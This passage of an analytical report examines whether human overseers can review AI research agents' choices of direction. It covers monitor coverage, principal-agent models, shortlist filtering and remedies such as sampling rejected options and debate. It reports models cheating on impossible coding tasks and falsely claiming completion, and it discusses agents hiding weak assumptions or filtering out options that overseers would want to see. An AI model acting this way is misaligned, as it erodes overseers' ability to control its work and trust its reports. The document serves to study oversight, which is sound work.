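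The agents were based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and further credit for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix a bug in the agents' software, and also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The agents did the rest of the engineering. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

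Both reviewers noted that their own early approaches had resembled the agents' first ideas. The main problem was that the agents tested these ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped them when the results were disappointing. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but it settled on the first method after five hours and disregarded the others. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

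A negative result from a weak test is a poor reason to drop an idea. Suppose an idea has a 20 per cent chance of being right. A small experiment would detect the effect 30 per cent of the time if the idea is right, and would find a false effect 5 per cent of the time if it is wrong. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right falls only to about 16 per cent. An experiment that would detect a real effect 90 per cent of the time would lower it to about 3 per cent. In the earlier example, it made sense to drop direction B after a month because that was enough work to settle the question, but the agents acted as if a few hours were enough. They also started with their most ambitious ideas, so by dropping them too readily they ended up with the weakest.

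Once the agents had settled on an approach, criticism hardly changed it. They had access to AI reviewers, including a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed the serious ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One of the original authors observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Neither agent started again, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They could have given the problem to a new agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but rarely did.

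The rejections were therefore due mainly to choices about which evidence to gather, when to drop an idea and when to start over. Poor execution also contributed, as both papers were hard to read and exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review. The choice of data was partly a matter of execution and partly one of research direction, since it is a step within a project but determined what the project could discover. The researchers disagree on whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to become locked in to an approach.

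Nobody ran the experiment that would separate these causes more cleanly, with a person making the strategy-level choices and the same agents doing the rest. The original papers are a partial substitute because they show what another approach to the same question produced, but their authors had spent months on the question and used far more computing power for training.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. A further run on the TabPFN question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had many of the same faults, but this time the agent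 spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying different hypotheses, and little was left when the agent began to test one on a larger scale. More recent models may do better.

Before the runs, twelve of the project's collaborators predicted the results. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, but this did not happen. Even specialists found it hard to predict which parts of the research the agents could do.

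Models did better in Anthropic's next-step test, where they often improved on a researcher's wrong turn. But Anthropic had already found the moment when a change was needed, and the models had not spent days on the failing approach. An agent working alone has to notice for itself that it should reconsider. Cai and colleagues found that restarting agents without their conversation history helped them leave an unproductive approach. A laboratory might therefore get better advice on whether to continue a project from an agent that has not worked on it.

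### Measuring whether review keeps pace

As agents do more research, people have more to review. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and initiatives than they can pursue. Claude reviews proposed changes to the company's code before they take effect. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic estimated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

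Anthropic also uses automated monitors for its research agents, about 30,000 of which were working at any one time in August. A monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human, Mint reports. If the 30,000 agents work around the clock, a human sees about one transcript for every 100,000 hours of agent work. This may be enough to catch dangerous actions, which is what the monitors are for, but an agent can spend a week on a worthless experiment without taking any action that such a monitor would need to block.

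*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how automation affects research and its oversight. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight people achieve. Enough staff and tools will not close the gap if a company chooses not to use them. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to review work and by leaving detailed logs. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work to review and researchers may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to notice mistakes.

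One proposed measure of strategy-level choices is a short survey that staff would answer whenever they were involved in a high-stakes company decision, such as setting research priorities or dividing computing power between teams. They would record whether an AI system had generated the options, analysed them, drafted the documents, flagged risks, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how it was overseen. The answers would help show whether the overseer thought of the three projects or picked them from an agent's list, which the share of planning decisions leaves open.

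The survey could be part of the approval process, but companies would first have to agree which decisions count as high-stakes. Staff may also understate the AI's role to protect their reputations. The answers could reveal a company's strategy, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They acknowledge that the survey would not measure whether the decisions were good.

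Another measure is how researchers spend their time, including how much they spend reviewing AI output. In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If each hour of agent work needed six minutes of review, a researcher would spend about two and a half hours a day reviewing. At ten agent workdays per human workday, review would fill the eight-hour day. Time is an imperfect measure, since an hour of skimming counts as much as an hour of careful reading, but a fall in review time per hour of agent work would be an early warning.

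Chan and colleagues also propose looking back at samples of AI-generated work, such as code and analyses of experiments, to see how much of it turned out to be defective. Companies would record what kind of review each item received and when somebody found the defect. The overall defect rate can rise because fewer items are reviewed closely, even if the agents' work is no worse. Suppose 4 per cent of closely reviewed items turn out to be defective, compared with 10 per cent of items that someone only glanced at. If the share receiving close review falls from 50 to 20 per cent, the overall defect rate rises from 7 to 8.8 per cent.

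Comparing closely reviewed work with the rest can mislead. If reviewers look most closely at the riskiest work, close review will appear less effective than it is. If nobody examines the rest again, its defects will stay hidden, making that work look better than it is. A laboratory could avoid both problems by choosing at random which items receive close review, then later checking a random sample of all the items.

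This method would be harder to apply to choices of direction, because a project can be free of defects and still have been the wrong choice. Chan and colleagues note that people may disagree about what counts as a defect even in a scientific paper, and may discover defects only long after publication. For a choice of direction, the laboratory would at least need to record the rejected options and what the overseer expected from each at the time. Otherwise a later reviewer would see only the project that went ahead.

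## The argument that choices of direction escape review

An overseer may have little influence over what a laboratory works on, even if the laboratory carefully records its approvals. According to this argument, the overseer can check the steps of a project but has no comparable way to check the choice of project. The agent that proposes the project knows more about the options than the overseer does. The options it turned down leave no record, so nobody can compare them with the one it recommended. The overseer therefore has no informed reason to refuse the proposal, and approves it.

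A poor choice of direction can escape review even if the agent deceives no one. Suppose the agent considers the detector, the test suite and the theory, sincerely concludes that the detector is best, and gives its real reasons. The overseer finds no fault with these reasons and agrees, and would do the same if the agent's judgement were poor.

Each premise is only partly true. NIH reviewers apparently recognise a few outstanding applications, and Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the results of small experiments fairly well, so checking directions is hard but not always impossible. An agent will usually know more about the literature and the experimental logs, but the overseer may know better which teams would adopt a test suite. Nobody can record the results of a project that never ran, but an agent can easily record that it considered the project and why it dropped it. The conclusion is therefore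 too strong, since an overseer who knows something about the options can sometimes refuse for a good reason. How often this happens and how much it matters depend on what the overseer knows and what the agent prefers.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A company's top executives have formal authority over its divisions but often rubber-stamp the projects the divisions propose.

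In their model, a superior and an agent choose among at least three projects that look identical until somebody investigates. With the overseer as the superior, let E be the probability that the overseer learns what the projects are worth, and e the probability that the agent does. An informed overseer chooses the best project, worth B. If only the agent is informed, it recommends its own favourite, which is worth αB to the overseer on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the agent's preferences match the overseer's. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the overseer can expect

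E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

An uninformed overseer sensibly approves whatever an informed agent recommends, because the recommendation is worth something on average. Choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing, since at least one project is very bad.

Suppose B is 100 units, α is 0.6, the agent is informed 90 per cent of the time and the overseer 30 per cent. The overseer can expect 30 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 60 = 67.8 units. If they refused every proposal they could not assess, they could expect only 30. But the agent makes the effective choice 63 per cent of the time and the overseer 30 per cent, while in the other 7 per cent neither is informed and nothing goes ahead. If a heavier workload reduces the overseer's chance of being informed to 10 per cent, the agent makes the effective choice 81 per cent of the time, and the overseer's expected payoff falls to 58.6.

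In this example, the overseer loses two-thirds of their control but less than a seventh of the payoff. Losing control matters less when α is high, and if α were 1, approving all of an informed agent's proposals without review would not reduce the payoff. α can be low even without bad intentions. In the model, agents may favour projects that help their careers or take less effort, and an AI agent trained on quick results might similarly favour projects that produce them. An overseer of research does not know α, and the results that would reveal it arrive late.

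Aghion and Tirole show that superiors investigate less when they supervise many agents or when a decision is urgent. An agent whose favourite project differs from the superior's might even gain by proposing it late, leaving less time to examine it, although the delay could make the superior suspicious. Both conditions apply to a laboratory that has thousands of agents to supervise and several competitors pressing it to decide quickly.

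Closer supervision also has a drawback in the model, because agents put less effort into finding good projects if they expect to be overruled. An AI agent may not lose motivation this way, but if its training rewards approved proposals, frequent refusals could teach it to propose only what the overseer already likes.

It is hard to measure how much control an overseer has. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting refusals as one method, but they warn that agents may withhold projects they expect a superior to reject. An overseer who approves 98 per cent of proposals may be approving them without scrutiny, or may have standards so well known that agents rarely submit proposals that fall short of them.

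### When a laboratory can measure neither results nor methods

The sociology of organisations offers another way to describe the problem. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) classifies work by whether managers can measure its results and whether they understand how to produce them.

| | Managers know which steps lead to success | Managers do not know which steps lead to success |
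|---|---|---|
| Managers can measure results | Apollo moon programme: check steps or results | Fashion boutique: check results |
| Managers cannot easily measure results | Tin-can plant: check steps | Research laboratory: neither check works |

A manager at a tin-can plant who sees every machine working properly knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique owner can check sales and markdowns. A research laboratory has no rules that lead to a breakthrough, and people may take ten or even fifty years to appreciate a discovery.

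Ouchi thought laboratories therefore rely on what he called clan control. They recruit people who have absorbed the values of their profession through long training, and they maintain those values through seminars, conferences and journal articles. He concluded that an organisation can tolerate great uncertainty about performance only if its members' goals hardly differ. In terms of the previous model, an overseer who can check neither steps nor results needs α close to 1.

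Clan control seems poorly suited to AI agents. It requires stable membership, because people acquire values slowly, whereas companies replace their models every few months. Its rituals are also less informative about agents than about people. Writing a scientific article has usually required years of training, so it is some evidence of a person's commitment to research, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote complete papers within a week. Companies try to train values into their models, but an overseer needs some other way to find out whether the training worked.

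Ouchi's framework classifies organisations, and he did not test it on laboratories. But it helps explain why more measurement may not solve the problem. He warned that a control system based on unreliable measurements tends to reward a narrow range of harmful behaviour.

### Three directions out of twenty

In the cases so far, the overseer knew which projects were available, but in Aghion and Tirole's model the agent chooses which of its findings to pass on. Suppose an agent considers 20 directions and shows the overseer three. If it picks the three at random, it will leave out the best direction 85 per cent of the time, and even an overseer with perfect judgement will then miss it.

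The overseer's choice still has some value, because the best of three is usually better than average. Let the directions be worth 20 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10 and a bell-curve distribution. The approved direction is then worth the following amounts on average:

| | Overseer picks one of the three at random | Overseer picks the best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shows three at random | 20.0 | 28.5 |
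| Agent shows the best three | 34.7 | 38.7 |

When an agent shortlists three proposals for an overseer, picking at random from the three best candidates gives better results on average than picking the best of three random candidates. The overseer should therefore pay at least as much attention to how the agent draws up the list as to the proposals on it.

A real filter would make mistakes that follow a pattern. For example, an agent may have learned that the overseer rarely approves theory projects and so leave them out to save time. If five of the 20 directions are theory projects, and each direction is equally likely to be the best, the best one will be a theory project a quarter of the time. In those cases the overseer will never see the best direction, and the laboratory's records will contain no rejected theory projects.

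The overseer could ask to see all 20. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which an AI suggests 20 ways to turn a vague concern into a precise question and a person evaluates them all. Africa expects that judging which research directions are worth pursuing will be the last part of alignment research that AI automates. Full lists remove the filter but take almost seven times as long to read. They also contain only what the agent thought of, so the overseer would have little choice if all 20 were versions of the detector.

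### Undetected errors in automated research

Bowkis and colleagues make the most developed case that human review of AI research may fail even if the AI deceives no one. They focus mainly on safety assessments, which estimate how likely a new model is to secretly pursue its own goals. Preparing one involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and which humans systematically misjudge. Steering a body of research is another such task. It includes deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

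Their comparison of the later human role to a funding body's is not very reassuring, because NIH scores predicted citations only weakly. They also point out that whole fields have misjudged directions. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, although there was little evidence for it.

The paper gives five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find than errors in human research. It does not apply each reason separately to choices of research direction, and some fit those choices better than others.

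Optimisation pressure is the most relevant reason that choices of research direction might escape review. Training on human approval favours work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. An agent trained to win approval for its proposals will tend to make its weakest assumptions hard to notice, even if it doesn't intend to hide them.

Correlated errors also matter for steering, because agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes, and ten papers may all depend on one doubtful theory of how language models behave. Ten agents that recommend the detector therefore provide less evidence than ten independent experts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their ratings reduces noise only as much as averaging about 1.8 independent ratings (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). Shared preferences could also narrow the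 whole body of research, as happened when the undirected agents in Wen and colleagues' study settled on similar ideas.

Another reason is that some arguments may be too difficult for humans to follow. An overseer might then have to choose between trusting the agent and refusing a valuable direction. This will probably matter more as agents become more capable.

The other two reasons apply less directly. One is that agents may make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. This is an error in carrying out a project. An agent could make a similar mistake in steering by overlooking an option that any human would have considered, but a reviewer who saw a full list would probably notice. The other reason is that agents produce more research than people can review carefully. Choices of direction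 are few compared with lines of code, but a reviewer who spends all day on code has less time for them.

Designing a measure for research to optimise is a choice of direction that is easy to mistake for a technical detail. Agents now optimise measures that people have chosen, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start designing the measures too. A flaw in such a measure would affect all later research that uses it, and an overseer who approves a new benchmark as a routine step may in effect be approving years of work.

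The evidence for these claims is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that models sometimes misrepresent their work, but the tasks were easy to check, and newer models may behave differently. The figures also do not measure whether human review misses more errors in AI proposals than in human ones.

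### Is judging easier than generating?

One reply is that overseers do not need to be as capable as their agents, because recognising good work is usually easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued this in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Football fans can tell which team is winning even though they could not play for either, and customers can compare smartphones they could not build.

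His evidence from research comes from NeurIPS, where writing a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two committees reached the same decision on 77 per cent of papers. That is 14.5 percentage points better than chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, and the committees were reading finished papers with results.

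Unlike most work, a research direction may be harder to judge than to produce, because an overseer has to judge it before it has results. An agent can write a proposal in minutes, while it may take six months or longer to find out what the project is worth. Producing an excellent direction is still difficult, but if agents can produce hundreds of plausible ones, recognising the excellent one becomes the main difficulty.

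Leike acknowledged several of these limits. He wrote that funding agencies have few tools for telling good research from bad. He also left open how much easier evaluation is without real-world feedback, and suggested that rewriting a program might be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it without running it. In one of his examples, buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test them without expensive laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor products. The same could happen with research proposals if agents compete for approval and nobody can check their forecasts.

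Leike had another argument for optimism. If alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. People do convince one another about science, so some judgement must be possible. But they often rely on experimental results, which a project does not yet have when an overseer approves it.

### Judging the agent instead of the proposal

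An overseer who cannot judge a proposal may still be able to judge whoever wrote it. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines what produced it. For example, a reader can assess a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by looking at its authors' reputations and its peer review. Unlike process-based approval, process-focused evaluation is a way to assess whether the agent is reliable.

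Most real judgements combine the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because the suspect would have had trouble inventing one. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a well-argued proposal is weaker evidence of a good project if its author could have argued just as well for a bad one, as a capable language model often can.

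Judging the agent has a clear advantage for choices of direction, because the overseer only needs to know that the agent generally chooses well and reports its options honestly, not what each rejected project would have produced. Carlsmith suggests studying how an AI's behaviour carries over from tasks people can evaluate to tasks they cannot. If people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success on the second would be some evidence that the model can manage the third.

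A laboratory could do the same with time. It could train an agent on choices whose value becomes clear within a day, test it on choices that take a month, and then decide whether to trust it with choices that take six months or more. But short tests reward projects with early results. An agent that always preferred the detector to the theory might therefore pass both tests, and the same preference could make it a poor judge of longer projects. Bowkis and colleagues object more generally that nobody can directly measure how well an ability carries over to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on that task.

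Tools that reveal what a model is trying to do could show whether the agent shares the overseer's goals, and so whether α is high. They would not show whether an agent that sincerely tries to choose good directions succeeds.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about research with frequent experimental feedback, which includes much of alignment research. He proposes automating that work first and using it to improve evaluation methods. This seems reasonable, though it will help least with the choice between the detector and the theory, because no experiment compares the two directly.

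### Correction by iteration

Science has made progress despite many bad choices of direction, because later work often exposes earlier mistakes. Experiments by Michelson and Morley in 1887, followed by Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905, led physicists to abandon the aether. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, but think it works less well in fields such as psychology.

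Late feedback weakens review. A laboratory that makes ten major choices a year and waits two years for results will make about 20 more choices before it learns from the first. Measuring progress with an early substitute for final results, as Leike recommends, gives faster feedback, but a substitute that works for comparing detectors may fail to register any progress on the theory project.

Iteration is also better at ending bad projects than at reviving neglected ones, which produce no results to learn from. In science, a neglected project is often rescued by someone with a different opinion and a separate source of funding. Applicants whom the NIH rejects can apply elsewhere, and a laboratory may try what a rival refused. If many laboratories came to rely on similar agents, they might all neglect the same directions, and such rescues would become rarer.

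Some feedback is dangerous to obtain. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. Benchmark scores eventually show whether a research idea for making AI more capable works. The most direct test of an idea for controlling a superintelligent AI would be to build one and see whether the idea works, and a failure could be catastrophic.

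Carlsmith similarly argues that developers can try again if a mistake in capabilities research wastes a training run, but may not get a second attempt after a mistake in the case for releasing a dangerous system. For most research, iteration is therefore a good reply to the argument, but it is a weaker one where results take years and a poor one where the only decisive test is a disaster. Even then, laboratories can learn something from weaker models if the lessons carry over to stronger ones.

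### Recording the rejected options

The simplest remedy is to make the agent list the directions it considered and explain why it dropped each one. Aghion and Tirole show in a footnote how this can restore some control to the superior. If one of the available projects would harm the superior, an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until the agent provides evidence ruling that project out. This works only if the superior can verify the evidence. An overseer can verify that a dataset exists or that a pilot failed, but not how much an untried theory would have been worth.

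The overseer can also check the filter by sampling. Suppose an agent shows three of 20 directions and always leaves out the best. If the overseer reads two of the 17 rejected proposals at random from each list, they have a 12 per cent chance of reading the best one. Over ten such lists, the chance of reading the best one at least once is about 71 per cent. They would still have to recognise it, but a few rejected proposals that look better than the approved ones would be a good reason to examine how the agent chooses.

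An agent rewarded for approval might fill its list with weak alternatives that make its favourite look better, so the sample should come from working logs, not from a list written for the overseer. This remedy seems to have only theoretical support, but it takes little effort and makes the other remedies work better.

### Predictions and stopping rules

An agent could also state in advance what it expects from each direction, with probabilities. Researchers have tested forecasting more thoroughly than the other remedies, and the best current models have done fairly well. But these tests mostly involved outcomes that arrived within months and did not depend on whether anyone approved a project.

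For longer projects, the agent could forecast early milestones, such as whether a theory will correctly predict the errors of a new model within three months. If another laboratory later runs a rejected project, the overseer can also check the agent's forecast for it. But rewarding the agent only for accurate forecasts would be a mistake, because it could improve its record by proposing predictable projects such as the detector.

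Stopping rules allow the overseer to approve a project provisionally and decide later whether it should continue. Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, in which the agent starts without permission and the superior can intervene afterwards at some loss. Suppose that stopping the detector would waste 10 units of work. The overseer should continue with the detector if the theory turns out to be worth 8 units more, and switch if it turns out to be worth 30 more. Later review therefore corrects only mistakes that are larger than the loss from stopping.

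Cai and colleagues had more success with reviewing at fixed times than with waiting for progress to stall, but their tasks had automatic scores. A theory project may have no such score, so its review rule would have to specify other evidence in advance. The rule should also require a minimum amount of work before an idea is dropped, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied abandoned promising ideas after a few hours.

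### Independent proposers and debate

An overseer who gets proposals from several sources depends less on any one of them. Ouchi describes a purchasing department in which 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year. For each item, they asked three or four manufacturers for a price, so they did not have to work out whether any manufacturer was efficient. Competing research proposals could similarly reduce an overseer's work, but only partly, because no price summarises a proposal's value.

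Suppose four agents each choose three directions at random from the same 20. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one of them lists the best direction is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for one agent. If all four share a filter and so choose the same three, the chance stays at 15 per cent. Real agents would probably fall between these cases, so an overseer should get proposals from people and from models by different developers instead of from several copies of one model, though there would be up to 12 proposals to read.

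Experiments have tested part of this idea. In Wen and colleagues' study, agents assigned different directions outperformed undirected agents, but Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving each agent a different human idea. Both studies measured the final score, not whether an overseer chose better when given several proposals.

In debate over proposals, one agent argues for the detector, another for the theory, and the overseer decides. The second agent has a reason to point out whatever the first left out, so debate could reduce the overseer's information disadvantage. It might also direct attention to a single claim that the decision depends on, such as whether other teams would use the detector.

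Debate is less helpful when neither agent knows the answer, as when the decision depends on whether the theory will work and both sides can only offer forecasts. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions a debate produces will still require difficult judgements, although debate remains useful if those questions are easier than the original one. They also note that existing methods do not specify how to combine uncertain answers that share assumptions. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate new work in string theory, even with help from AI debaters. According to Africa, work on debate at Google DeepMind has gone slowly despite strong teams, partly because the judges' errors were too similar.

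Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to test such methods. Researchers could give non-experts tasks that experts can grade, or use finished projects that a model has not seen in training, and compare different teams and methods of review. For choices of direction, researchers could stop the record of a finished project at a major decision and have overseers choose a direction using a single recommendation, a full list of options, or a debate. This would show which method best helps people recognise a direction that worked, but not whether that direction was better than the ones the original team dropped, unless somebody also ran those.
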